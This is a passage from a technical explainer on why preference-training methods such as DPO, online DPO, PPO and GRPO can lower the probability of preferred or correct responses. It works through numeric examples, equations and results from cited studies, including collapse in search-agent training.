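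The gold pairs may also have contrasted more sharply than the model's own, so this comparison changes two things at once. A filtering experiment by Razin and colleagues helps to separate them. They ranked the model's own pairs by length-normalised CHES score, which measures how similar the model's internal representations of the two answers are, and kept the 5% with the lowest scores. The remaining pairs were still all written by the model, but DPO now raised the refusal rate, whereas training on all the pairs with an added supervised term had only prevented it from dropping. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but when more were kept, training lowered the refusal rate again.

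Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have low scores, so the filter mostly selected pairs with a real difference in meaning. It also left far less data, which might limit a fall in the probability of preferred responses but wouldn't by itself explain why the refusal rate rose. The contrast between the two answers seems to have mattered more than where they came from.

### Other runs on self-written pairs

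The two DPO runs from Tajwar and colleagues fit this pattern. The probability of preferred responses fell for Pythia-1.4B, which trained on pairs it had generated itself, and rose for Mistral-7B, which trained on pairs from other models. The runs differ in other ways too, but they don't support the idea that training on self-generated pairs prevents the fall.

In their toy problem, too, the reference model generated every pair, and IPO still lowered the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses once there were many prompts. The lost probability went to responses outside the dataset.

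*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a larger experiment with Llama-2-70b-chat on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The model writes several worked solutions to each problem, and each training pair contains a correct solution and an incorrect one. After each round, the newly trained model writes the solutions for the next round. With DPO alone, the log-probability of the correct solutions fell during training. It fell most when the model had first undergone supervised fine-tuning on those same solutions, perhaps because fine-tuning left it little room to rise.

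Adding a supervised term on the correct solution, usually called an NLL (negative log-likelihood) term, stopped its probability from falling. Over several rounds of training with this term, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 55.6% to 81.6%. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found the same contrast in a toy problem, where the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses both went to zero under plain DPO but separated as intended once the loss included the NLL term. Both comparisons changed the loss while keeping the data the same.

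*AIPO* (2024), which also trains on self-written responses over several rounds, divides the NLL term by the length of the preferred response. If $\lambda$ is the term's weight and $u$ is again the margin gained over the reference, the ratio of the update weights becomes

$$\frac{d_w}{d_l} = 1 + \frac{\lambda}{n_w\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta u)}.$$

For a 200-token response with $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio starts at 1.1. It reaches 1.2 once the margin has grown by 11 and 8.5 once it has grown by 50. In the earlier worked example, where the band began at 1.2, the preferred response's probability would fall at first and then recover. This term protects long responses less than short ones.

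Before adding the term, *AIPO* used α-DPO, a variant that gives extra weight to the reference model's margin. Like the reference model itself, this weight can't change the direction of a step on a single pair. The log-probabilities of both responses fell even though the model had written them, but its performance still improved. *AIPO* interprets the fall as a sign that the model's output distribution has shifted, which agrees with the general rule that samples from the starting model lose log-probability on average under any training objective.

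The source of a preferred response therefore doesn't determine whether DPO raises or lowers its probability. DPO can lower the probability of preferred responses that the model wrote itself and raise the probability of ones that other models wrote.

### What on-policy pairs do guarantee

Self-written pairs still have an advantage, and the same general rule shows what it is. For pairs of random samples from the starting model, the mean changes in the two log-probabilities add up to $-2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, and their difference is the mean gain in margin. Solving the two equations for the preferred responses gives

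$$\overline{\Delta z_w} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\overline{\Delta M} - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi),$$

where the bars denote averages over such pairs. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the margin grew by 0.46 and the KL divergence was 0.092, so the preferred responses gained 0.14.

Preferred responses become less likely on average only if the KL divergence exceeds half the gain in margin. For small changes to the model, the margin grows in proportion to the change and the KL divergence in proportion to its square. So if early training widens the margin, it must also make preferred responses more likely on average. They can become less likely only later, once the model has moved some way from its starting point. With pairs from other sources, preferred responses can become less likely from the first step.

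The equation describes new pairs sampled from the starting model. Curves for the training pairs may look quite different, because the model can memorise those pairs and updates for one prompt can interfere with another. The equation also assumes that the responses are a plain random sample. It holds only roughly when developers pair the best of several candidates with the worst, or sample at a temperature that favours likely tokens, as many do.

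On-policy sampling can also reduce one cause of the fall in the preferred response's probability while making another worse. A DPO step can lower the probability of both responses only if the dispreferred one has the larger gradient norm. If the same model writes both, neither should consistently have the larger norm, unless quality is correlated with probability. But two answers from one model are also likely to resemble each other, as the refusals did, which increases the overlap between their gradients.

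### The squeezing effect

Another argument for training on the model's own responses concerns the rejected response in each pair. When training pushes down a response that is already very unlikely under the model, most of the freed probability goes to whatever is currently most likely. Ren (2025) calls this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a thesis that builds on earlier work with Danica Sutherland.

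It appears even when a model chooses between only three responses. Each response has a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. A gradient descent step of size $\eta$ that lowers the log-probability of response $k$ reduces the score of $k$ by $\eta(1 - p_k)$ and raises the score of every other response $j$ by $\eta\,p_j$, so the most probable alternative gets the biggest increase. Starting from probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, one step with $\eta = 1$ gives the following results.

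| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| After pushing down C | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| After pushing down A | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.06 |

Pushing down C frees only 0.04 of probability, but A gains 0.11, mostly from B. Pushing down A instead raises B by 0.11.

For a small step, the change in the log-probability of B when training pushes down another response $k$ is approximately

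$$\Delta \log p_B \approx \eta\left(p_B + p_k - S\right), \qquad S = \sum_j p_j^2.$$

The number $S$ is the chance that two draws from the model give the same response, so it is high when one response has most of the probability. Here $S = 0.555$. The change in B is $-0.255\eta$ when $k$ is C and $+0.395\eta$ when $k$ is A. The quantity $S - p_B - p_k$ is also the gradient overlap of B and $k$ with respect to the scores. The squeezing effect is therefore a case of the gradient overlap in the earlier equations, and it arises even if the two responses share no words.

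The formula shows why sampling the rejected response from the model should help. When the model generates an alternative to B, it produces A 93% of the time and C 7%, so the average change in B is $+0.35\eta$. This average is positive whenever more than one response has nonzero probability. A rejected response from another writer may be one that the trained model would almost never produce, like C.

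DPO also pushes the preferred response up, though, and in this small model that push is always strong enough to keep its probability from falling. If B is preferred to C and both update weights are 1, B's score rises by 1, C's falls by 1 and A's stays the same, so B's probability rises from 0.25 to 0.49. Squeezing can lower the preferred response's probability only if the downward pushes affect it more strongly than the upward push does.

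That can happen in a language model, which chooses one token at a time. Training pushes down each token of the rejected response given the tokens before it, but the model shares its parameters across contexts, so some of the effect carries over to the preferred response. Suppose B is the next token in the preferred response. To first order, the upward push on B adds $1.055\eta$ to its log-probability, and each downward push on an improbable token such as C subtracts $0.255\eta$ if it carries over in full. Five such pushes would outweigh the upward push. A rejected response may contain hundreds of tokens, though most pushes will carry over only in part.

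DPO does little to avoid pushing down responses that are already improbable. Its gradient weight starts at $\beta/2$ for every pair, however unlikely the rejected response is. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images as well as text, links the squeezing effect to these "easy negatives". It argues that the rejected response's part of the gradient often stays too large even when the loss is already small.

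### Do unlikely rejected responses do more harm?

The squeezing formula covers a single update, but a DPO run makes thousands, which also push preferred responses up. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn against extending the formula to whole runs. They tested whether pushing dispreferred responses down steers the model towards its eventual answers.

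They trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on UltraFeedback and collected the final model's answers to held-out prompts. At earlier checkpoints, they used the gradients to estimate whether the next update would make those answers more likely, separately for the push up on preferred responses and the push down on rejected ones. If squeezing were the main cause of the model's changes, the downward pushes should have moved it steadily towards its final answers. On prompts like those in training, the downward pushes had no clear effect of that kind, and the upward pushes caused most of the movement.

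Results differed on prompts from another dataset, HH-RLHF. Early in training, the upward pushes moved the model towards its final answers and the downward pushes moved it away. Later, these effects reversed. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar late change. The experiment is evidence against the simple explanation that pushing down rejected responses moves probability to the model's most likely answer throughout training. It doesn't explain why the probability of preferred responses falls, because the final answers aren't the preferred responses from the training pairs.

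Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, varied only the source of the rejected responses. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to write code, first by supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions from GPT-4o and then by DPO. For DPO, the preferred response was always another correct GPT-4o solution. The rejected response was always incorrect and came from the original version of the model being trained, its fine-tuned version, or a smaller model.

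Smaller models also supplied better rejected responses in mathematics. All 18 combinations that used a smaller model's responses gave better results on held-out problems than using failures from either version of the model being trained. For the 14-billion-parameter model, Cai and colleagues mixed rejected responses from its original version with some from a Llama model of about a billion parameters. The share of correct solutions rose from 59.73% when none of the rejected responses came from the Llama model to 63.28% when all of them did.

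Cai and colleagues also gathered several incorrect solutions from each source and compared using the ones the fine-tuned model was more likely to produce with using the ones it was less likely to produce. The less likely solutions worked better for every source, which is the opposite of what the squeezing argument would suggest. With a 1.5-billion-parameter source, for example, using the less likely solutions led to 63.14% correct solutions, compared with 61.88% for the more likely ones.

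Cai and colleagues suggest that a strong model's own failures are often nearly correct, so they share most of their content with the correct solution and leave little useful contrast. That agrees with the refusal experiment. Squeezing could also be harmless here, or even help, because after fine-tuning on correct solutions the model's most probable answer may well be correct. Their main results are task scores, not log-probabilities, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. They do show that taking the rejected response from the model itself isn't always better.

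### Online DPO

Another weakness of a fixed dataset, whoever wrote it, is that it doesn't change as the model changes. When DPO trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", "Yes" gained probability, but no pair contained "Yes", so the loss couldn't correct this. In online DPO, the model would soon start to answer "Yes", a judge would prefer "No", and the next update would push "Yes" down. The refusal experiment might also have turned out differently. Once the model began to comply with unsafe requests, more of its pairs would have contained one refusal and one compliant answer, which differ clearly from each other.

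*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* proves a related result about DPO's optimum. Given any model that minimises the loss, one can construct others that minimise it equally well by multiplying the probabilities of all responses in the data by the same factor, which may be very small, and distributing the remaining probability among other responses in any way. If the pairs covered every possible response, this would be impossible, because the probabilities must add up to one. Online sampling moves towards full coverage by adding the model's likely responses to the data, but it won't do much about harmful responses that are too rare to appear in a sample.

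Implementations differ in how often they renew the data and whether they update the reference model. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) describes a version that uses new pairs for every batch of prompts and keeps the reference fixed. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* uses longer rounds. It trains on one dataset, then uses the resulting model as the reference for the next round and to help generate new data. Many authors would call this iterative DPO.

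According to the same work's theorem on single steps, a DPO step raises the probability of a response $y$ if its true win rate is above the rate the model implies, and lowers it if the true rate is below. The true win rate is the chance that a judge prefers $y$ to a response it is paired with in the data. The implied rate is the average of $\sigma(\beta \log t_y - \beta \log t_{y'})$ over these paired responses $y'$, where $t$ is again the factor by which a response's probability has changed since the reference.

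In online sampling, each response is compared with others from the current model. A mediocre response is often preferred while the model writes mostly bad ones, but less often as the model improves. Its probability can then fall even though the response itself is no worse.

The theorem leaves out gradient overlap. Its formula multiplies the gap between the two rates by the response's own squared gradient and has no term for the effect of other responses. Under this formula, responses outside the data keep exactly the same probability, so they can't absorb the probability lost when both responses in a pair fall. In a test with a single pair, the preferred response rose in probability and the dispreferred one fell, as the theorem predicts. After one step on a large set of pairs, many preferred responses fell, and the paper attributes this partly to similarities in meaning between responses.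 The condition therefore helps explain how competition changes, but it can't rule out likelihood displacement in online DPO.

The equation for on-policy pairs gives a stronger result for averages, because it includes every effect of overlap. In online DPO the current model, $\pi_t$, takes the place of the starting model, and the equation applies afresh to each step:

$$\overline{\Delta z_w} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\overline{\Delta M} - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi_{t+1}).$$

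When steps are small, the KL divergence is tiny compared with the gain in margin, so any step that widens the margin on new pairs from the current model raises the probability of their preferred responses on average. With a fixed set of on-policy pairs, this holds only near the start of training. The probability of some individual preferred responses can still fall at every step, and large learning rates or long gaps between samples weaken the result.

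Tajwar and colleagues compared the rewards reached with fixed and on-policy pairs. To form the on-policy pairs, the current model generated several responses to each prompt and a reward model ranked them. On a toy problem in which the best responses were unlikely under the starting model, the final reward was 0.92 with on-policy pairs and 0.82 with fixed ones. They also trained language models to give the shortest possible answers. When the training data resembled the starting model's own answers, both methods reached an average length of 1, but training took 0.4 hours with on-policy pairs and 1.3 hours with fixed ones. When the lengths in the data were distributed very differently from those of the starting model's answers, the average length was 0 with on-policy pairs and 11.8 with fixed ones, with a large spread between the fixed-pair runs. When the target was the average length in the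 dataset, so the model had to change little, the methods did about equally well.

These are artificial tasks, and the gains in reward could come from better coverage, from a reversal of the fall in preferred responses, or from both. A lower online loss isn't a reliable sign of a better model. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) constructs two models with online DPO losses of 0.51 and 0.78 and shows that ranking them by loss doesn't match ranking them by win rate against the comparison model. The calculation uses fully online samples and exact preference probabilities, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the mismatch.

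### A fall on old pairs and a fall on current pairs

In online DPO, the preferred response is different at every step, so a researcher who reports that its log-probability fell has to specify which responses they measured and which two versions of the model they compared.

Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the starting model mostly writes C. Each round of training uses $\beta = 1$ and reaches the exact optimum, which multiplies the three probabilities by $e^2$, $e$ and 1 and rescales them to sum to 1. The new model then becomes the reference for the next round. When two different responses are drawn from a model, the one with the higher reward counts as preferred.

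| Round | A | B | C | This round's preferred responses: change during the round | First round's preferred responses: change since the start | Mean log-probability of current responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | | | −0.90 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.28 | +0.57 | +0.57 | −1.09 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.07 | +0.34 | +0.55 | −0.82 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.01 | +0.18 | +0.15 | −0.45 |
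| 4 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.002 | +0.08 | −0.42 | −0.22 |

Training goes perfectly here, and the best response ends with 95% of the probability. Each round's preferred responses gain probability during that round. But by the end of round 4, the first round's preferred responses are less likely than they were at the start, so those pairs show likelihood displacement.

Response B accounts for the difference. At the start, it is usually compared with C, and it wins about 67% of its comparisons with other responses. The implied rate at the start of a round is 50%, so B's probability rises. After the first round, B is compared with A more often and wins only 48%, so its probability falls from then on. If the reference stayed fixed at the starting model, training would stop at the probabilities of round 1, where the true and implied rates agree, and B would keep its gain. Whether old preferred responses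 eventually become less likely can therefore depend on whether the code resets the reference between rounds.

Old preferred responses can also lose probability when training doesn't directly push them down. Ren tracked the log-probabilities of rephrased training answers during supervised fine-tuning of Pythia and Qwen models. These rose at first and later fell, because the training answers kept taking a larger share of the fixed total probability. In online DPO, newer and better answers may take probability from older ones in the same way.

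The last column of the table corresponds to the log-probability of each new response when the model generates it, which training software can easily record as a curve. Its average is minus the entropy of the model's output distribution, so it shows how concentrated that distribution is. In the example it drops in round 1, when the preferred responses gain most, and climbs through round 4, when the old preferred responses fall below their starting level. Longer answers would also lower it. The curve's direction therefore doesn't show whether good answers are losing probability or whether online DPO has prevented that fall.

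A fair comparison of offline and online DPO needs at least two measurements. The first tracks the probabilities of a fixed set of outside pairs through both runs, to show how each method affects the same preferred answers. The second scores each new batch of pairs just before and just after the update that uses them, to show whether training raises the probability of the answers the judge has just preferred. *AIPO* reports that the probability of the model's own preferred responses fell. Published before-and-after scores for each batch would show whether the fall began within each update or built up as the model moved on to other answers.

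## Reinforcement learning: PPO and GRPO

PPO uses preference pairs only to train its reward model. It then updates the language model on responses that model has just written, rather than on the preferred responses in the dataset. This removes some causes of the fall seen under DPO, but a good response can still lose probability when the model learns to favour a better or more common one. There is little direct evidence on how often this happens with PPO. There is more evidence on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a simpler relative of PPO, which sometimes makes correct answers less likely.

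### PPO's update, step by step

One round of PPO goes as follows, with numbers for a single response.

1. The current model writes a response to a prompt.
2. The reward model scores the response. Suppose the score is 2.
3. The training code subtracts the KL penalty, which is $\beta$ times the response's change in log-probability from the reference model. If the log-probability has risen from −100 to −90 and $\beta = 0.05$, the penalty is 0.5, which leaves 1.5.
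4. A value model, trained alongside the language model, estimates how much reward to expect for this prompt. If the estimate is 1.2, the response has an advantage of 0.3. In practice the code computes an advantage for each token, using the value model's estimates at successive points in the response.
5. A gradient step raises the log-probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage.
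6. The code usually takes several steps on the same batch, with clipping to limit the change, before the model writes a new batch.

Clipping works on the ratio $\gamma$ between a token's current probability and its probability when the model wrote it. For a token with advantage $A$, PPO maximises

$$\min\big(\gamma A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\gamma,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a common setting, the upward push on a good token stops once its probability has risen by 20%, and the downward push on a bad token stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. If a good token has become less likely since the model wrote it, the upward push continues. DPO has no comparable limit on the dispreferred response, but PPO's limit still allows large drops. If every token of a 200-token response falls by 20%, the response's log-probability drops by about 45, and the limits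 reset with the next batch.

*LLM Post-Training* (2025), a survey, contrasts PPO's advantages and clipping with DPO's direct comparison of log-probabilities. The choice of training responses is more relevant to the fall in preferred-response probability. A pair loss pushes up the preferred response and pushes down the rejected one in every pair in the dataset, however unlikely the model is to write them. Under PPO, a response influences the update in proportion to how often the model produces it. PPO therefore doesn't push down improbable responses from other sources, which is where the squeezing effect is strongest, but it doesn't push up improbable preferred responses either.

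The reference model also has more influence in PPO than in DPO, because the penalty changes with the response's probability. If the log-probability in the example had dropped from −100 to −110, the penalty would have become a bonus of 0.5. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the penalty as a way to prevent degeneration. The penalty can make neglected responses more likely again, but it acts only on responses that the model still generates.

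### How a good response can lose probability

Even a PPO step with perfect information can lower the probability of a response that is better than average. Suppose a model chooses among three responses, each with its own adjustable score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because the responses share no words, the only link between them is that their probabilities add up to one. The baseline is the average reward, 0.69.

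| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Reward | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Advantage | +0.31 | +0.21 | −0.69 |
| Probability × advantage | +0.186 | +0.021 | −0.207 |
| Change in log-probability, per unit of step size | +0.134 | −0.031 | −0.259 |

The last row is the exact policy gradient, the step that PPO would take on average if it sampled endlessly and clipping played no part. For response $i$ it is

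$$\Delta \log p_i \;\propto\; p_i A_i - \sum_j p_j^2 A_j.$$

The first term is the change in the response's own score, and the sum, here 0.052, is the amount subtracted for every response when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. B has a reward of 0.9 and a positive advantage, but the model generates it only a tenth of the time, so the increase in its score is smaller than the amount subtracted. B's probability therefore falls, and A's rises.

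A researcher could easily miss this fall by checking B only after the model has written it. When the model writes B, the update raises B's log-probability by 0.265. The update lowers it by 0.074 when the model writes A and by 0.041 when it writes C. Weighted by how often each response occurs, these changes average −0.031, so a researcher who tracks B throughout will see the fall.

A pair loss can raise B's probability more than PPO does. If the training pair is B against C, raising B's score and lowering C's by equal amounts increases B's log-probability by 1.2 per unit of change, because the loss doesn't compare B with A. PPO compares each response with everything else the model writes, including A.

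B falls even when it earns the same reward as A. If both earn a reward of 1, as two correct solutions to a maths problem would, the exact step raises A, the more common answer, by 0.132 and lowers B, the rarer one, by 0.018.

There is a guarantee for correct answers as a group, though. When rewards are 1 or 0, the model's success rate is the total probability of the correct responses, and a small step changes it by

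$$\Delta P(\text{correct}) \approx \sum_{i\ \text{correct}} p_i\, \Delta \log p_i.$$

If the success rate rises, the mean log-probability of correct responses must rise too, provided that each response is weighted by how often the model writes it. In the example with two correct responses, the weighted mean rises by 0.111 even though the probability of B falls. The result for online DPO is similar, since a small step that widens the margin on new pairs also raises the log-probability of their preferred responses on average. Neither result applies to the preferred responses in a fixed dataset, which the model may rarely write.

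The KL penalty has no effect on the first step, because the model and the reference are still identical and the penalty is at its minimum. It does affect where B ends up. The best model under the penalised objective multiplies each starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. With the original rewards and $\beta = 1$, B ends at 0.113, slightly above its starting value, despite the initial fall. With $\beta = 0.1$ it ends at 0.058, because the weaker penalty lets the best response take nearly all the probability. B ends above its starting value when $\beta$ is greater than about 0.25, so a strong enough penalty preserves good alternatives.

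### Evidence on PPO itself

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect that preferred responses are less likely to lose probability under PPO than under DPO. In its example there are three responses, and the only training pair prefers the first to the second. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never produces the third. DPO's loss reaches its minimum whenever the second response has probability zero, so a model that gives the first response 0.1 and the third 0.9 minimizes the loss, even though the preferred response has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1. PPO gives all the probability to the first response, because the KL penalty is infinite if the model gives any to the third.

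This example completes Xu and colleagues' proof that every model PPO can find also minimises DPO's loss, but that DPO's loss has other minima PPO can't reach. The second part requires the reference model to give some response a probability of exactly zero, which a language model with a softmax output never does. Without such zeros, any model that minimises DPO's loss defines a reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, that fits the pairs equally well, and PPO trained on that reward would return the same model. The theorem therefore doesn't separate the two methods for ordinary language models. In practice, the difference comes from how the learned reward model scores responses outside the pairs.

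Suppose the reference model assigns the third response a probability of 0.01 and the other two 0.495 each. The reward model correctly scores the first two at 1 and 0 but wrongly scores the third at 2. With $\beta = 1$, the preferred response's probability rises to 0.70 at PPO's optimum, and the third's rises to only 0.04. With $\beta = 0.1$, the preferred response's probability falls to 0.002 and the third gets almost all the rest. Whether PPO protects the preferred response therefore depends on both the accuracy of the reward model and the strength of the penalty.

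In a small experiment, Xu and colleagues trained simple networks on eight prompts, each with eight possible responses, one of which was best. The preference data covered only some of the prompt-response pairs. DPO raised the probability of some responses outside the data, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model made similar mistakes about them, but PPO still found the best response to each prompt, which Xu and colleagues credit to the KL penalty. The best responses must therefore have gained probability under PPO, and any other response that had won a comparison would have become less likely.

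A brief search found no published measurement of how PPO changes the log-probabilities of preferred responses in a fixed dataset of real text. The claim that PPO does not lower them therefore rests on theory and indirect evidence.

Ivison and colleagues nearly ran the experiment that would settle the question. They trained TÜLU 2 13B, an open chat model, with DPO and with PPO on five preference datasets. For each dataset, they used the same preference pairs to train the DPO model and PPO's reward model, and ran PPO on the prompts from those pairs. They reported benchmark scores, on which PPO averaged 0.7 points higher, but not log-probabilities. Because they released their models and data, anyone could compute the log-probabilities of the preferred responses under the starting model, the DPO model and the PPO model.

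They observed that the PPO models were far more likely than the DPO models to write out their reasoning before answering maths or reasoning problems. This suggests that PPO would lower the probability of the preferred response in at least some pairs, because a model that moves towards worked solutions probably makes short, direct answers less likely, including those that annotators had preferred. Such a fall would reflect a change of style and needn't be harmful.

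### GRPO and lazy likelihood displacement

GRPO drops PPO's value model. For each prompt, the current model generates a group of responses. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in the response gets the same advantage. Developers often use GRPO for maths, where a program can check the final answer and give a reward of 1 or 0.

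If two answers out of eight are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58. The upward pushes add up to 3.46, and so do the downward pushes. This balance holds for any mix of right and wrong answers. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, show that GRPO with such rewards amounts to preference training between two groups, the correct and the incorrect answers. Let $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ be the average gradients of the log-probabilities in the two groups. To first order, the mean log-probability of the sampled correct answers changes in proportion to

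$$|\bar s_+|^2 - \bar s_+ \!\cdot \bar s_-.$$

This equation is the same as the one for DPO, but with group averages in place of single responses. Correct answers lose probability if the gradient overlap between the groups is large enough.

Deng and colleagues tested this one question at a time. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on problems from MATH, a dataset of competition problems, and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on problems from AIME, a harder competition. Each model wrote eight answers to each question, and the researchers kept the questions with both correct and incorrect answers. For each one, they made a single GRPO update, measured the average change in the log-probability of its correct answers, and then reset the model.

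For the DeepSeek model, the correct answers became less likely on what Deng and colleagues call a significant portion of the questions. For the two Qwen models, many questions showed only a very small change. They named the effect lazy likelihood displacement. It occurs for a correct response $y^+$ if

$$\log \pi_{\text{after}}(y^+ \mid x) < \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y^+ \mid x) + \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that is zero or positive.

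The definition of lazy displacement is looser than the one for DPO, which requires the mean over a dataset to fall. A single response can qualify, even if its probability rises. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a response that becomes 5% more likely counts as lazily displaced. Whether a gain counts as small also depends on the learning rate, since a small enough step changes every response by less than $\epsilon$. Reports of lazy displacement under GRPO are therefore comparable to DPO's falls only for questions with negative changes.

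To isolate the effect of the incorrect answers, Deng and colleagues repeated the updates with every negative advantage set to zero. To first order, this positive-only update changes the log-probability of the correct answers by $|\bar s_+|^2$, which can't be negative. The GRPO result differs from this by the overlap term. The correct answers gained much more than under GRPO, several times more for many of the worst-affected questions. But for some questions with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they gained more under full GRPO, as expected when the overlap is negative. Ren describes a similar test on 40 MATH questions, where the correct answers to most questions also gained more from the positive-only update.

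Overlap may not explain the full size of the gap, because an optimiser such as AdamW tends to keep the overall step at a similar size whatever the gradient. Without the incorrect answers, more of that step goes towards raising the probability of the correct ones, so they would gain more even with no overlap. Ren also increased the learning rate to make the changes visible, which makes the first-order equations less accurate.

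These falls are consistent with the guarantee for correct answers as a group, because the guarantee assumes that the update averages over everything the model might write. Under that assumption, the average gradients of correct and incorrect answers point in opposite directions, so their overlap can't be positive. When the update uses only eight answers, the overlap can be positive. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and we draw two samples. In 81% of cases both are the common token, and their gradients overlap by +0.02. In 18% they differ, with an overlap of −0.18, and in 1% both are the rare token, with an overlap of +1.62. The average overlap is zero, but most pairs have a positive overlap. The same can happen in a small group of answers, so correct answers may lose probability on many individual questions even if the expected change is positive.

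The most harmful incorrect answers were nearly right. One question in the maths data asks how many odd primes are below 30. The incorrect answer lists all the primes correctly, but later leaves out 29 and gives 8 instead of 9. GRPO lowers the probability of every token in that answer, including the correct steps. Other harmful answers reached the right result in the wrong format, or reached the length limit after stating the right result several times.

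Deng and colleagues extended an analysis of DPO by Razin and colleagues to predict which questions would be affected. They scored each question using the similarity between the model's internal representations of correct and incorrect answers. For the DeepSeek model, five of the ten highest-scoring questions were also among the ten with the smallest likelihood changes, compared with fewer than two expected by chance. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the overlap was six questions.

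Their remedy, NTHR (negative token hidden reward), applies the same idea to single tokens. It estimates how much pushing down each token of an incorrect answer would lower the likelihood of the correct answers, and weakens the push on the tokens that would lower it most. In one-update tests, this improved the likelihood change on every question, while sparing the same number of randomly chosen tokens helped only modestly. The effect therefore depends on which tokens are pushed down as well as on the total strength of the push.

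In full training runs, NTHR improved accuracy modestly. On five maths benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 41.1% with ordinary GRPO and 41.9% with NTHR. Most of that difference comes from solving one more of the 30 AIME 2024 problems. Qwen2.5-3B improved more, from 33.9% to 36.3%. With positive-only training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 39.8%, less than with ordinary GRPO, although positive-only training usually raised the likelihood of correct answers more. Penalising incorrect answers evidently teaches the model something useful, even when it limits the rise in the likelihood of correct ones.

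### Falling likelihood and collapse in search agents

The effect is more serious in models that learn to use a search engine. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters that write a search query, read the passages it returns, search again if necessary and then answer. The GRPO reward depended only on the final answer. The reward collapsed within 300 training steps in all four models.

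They describe three phases. At first, the likelihood of correct responses stayed nearly constant while the reward rose. From about step 60 to step 120, the likelihood declined slowly while the reward kept rising. After that, the likelihood dropped sharply, the gradients grew very large, and training broke down. Anyone who watched only the reward would have seen no problem until the third phase.

If the likelihood curve follows newly written responses, as training logs usually do, it also falls whenever the model's outputs become more varied, so the curve alone doesn't show that updates were lowering the probability of correct answers. Deng and colleagues therefore repeated the one-update test at different points in the training of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on whichever of the first 50 training questions had both correct and incorrect responses. Between steps 120 and 140, a single GRPO update lowered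 the probability of correct responses that the model had just written on more than half of these questions.

The entropy of the model's outputs rose sharply before the collapse, and some responses turned into strings of unrelated words. The squeezing effect would have lowered entropy by concentrating probability on the most likely tokens, so it can't be the whole explanation here, even though incorrect responses cause the damage in both accounts.

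Deng and colleagues attribute this mostly to the similarity between correct and incorrect responses. In one example, two responses to a question about the 2015 final of an Australian rugby league competition used nearly identical search queries and retrieved the same passages. One answered "North Queensland Cowboys" and the other "North Queensland", which counted as wrong. GRPO then lowered the probability of the second response's search query along with that of its incomplete answer. By step 140, about 60% of incorrect responses began with a query that retrieved the same documents as a correct response's query.

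Shared wording alone doesn't explain the fall. Ren points out that the pushes on tokens shared by correct and incorrect responses tend to cancel, because the advantages in a group average zero. Suppose five of ten responses are correct, so each correct response has an advantage of +1 and each incorrect one −1. If all five correct responses and three of the incorrect ones contain the same query word for word, the pushes on it add up to +2, and its probability still rises. The fall must come from queries that are similar but not identical, from chance imbalances within a group, or from later parts of the responses. The 60% figure counts queries with matching results, whatever their wording, so it fits the explanation based on similar queries.

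Text from the search engine may worsen the decline in likelihood. It differs from what the model would write, and the model gave lower probabilities to its own words after each further round of search. Deng and colleagues argue that improbable incorrect responses produce larger gradients and so interfere more with the correct ones. As the likelihood of all responses falls, this interference grows and lowers the likelihood further, a cycle they call a death spiral.

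The proposed remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty when an update lowers the total log-probability of a search query or answer in a response with a non-negative advantage. Only the tokens that became less likely contribute to the penalty. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, training collapsed at around step 200 without the penalty and at around step 220 with a penalty weight of 0.01, but stayed stable with a weight of 0.2. On seven question-answering benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 0.480 with the penalty, compared with 0.350 without it at the best checkpoint before collapse.

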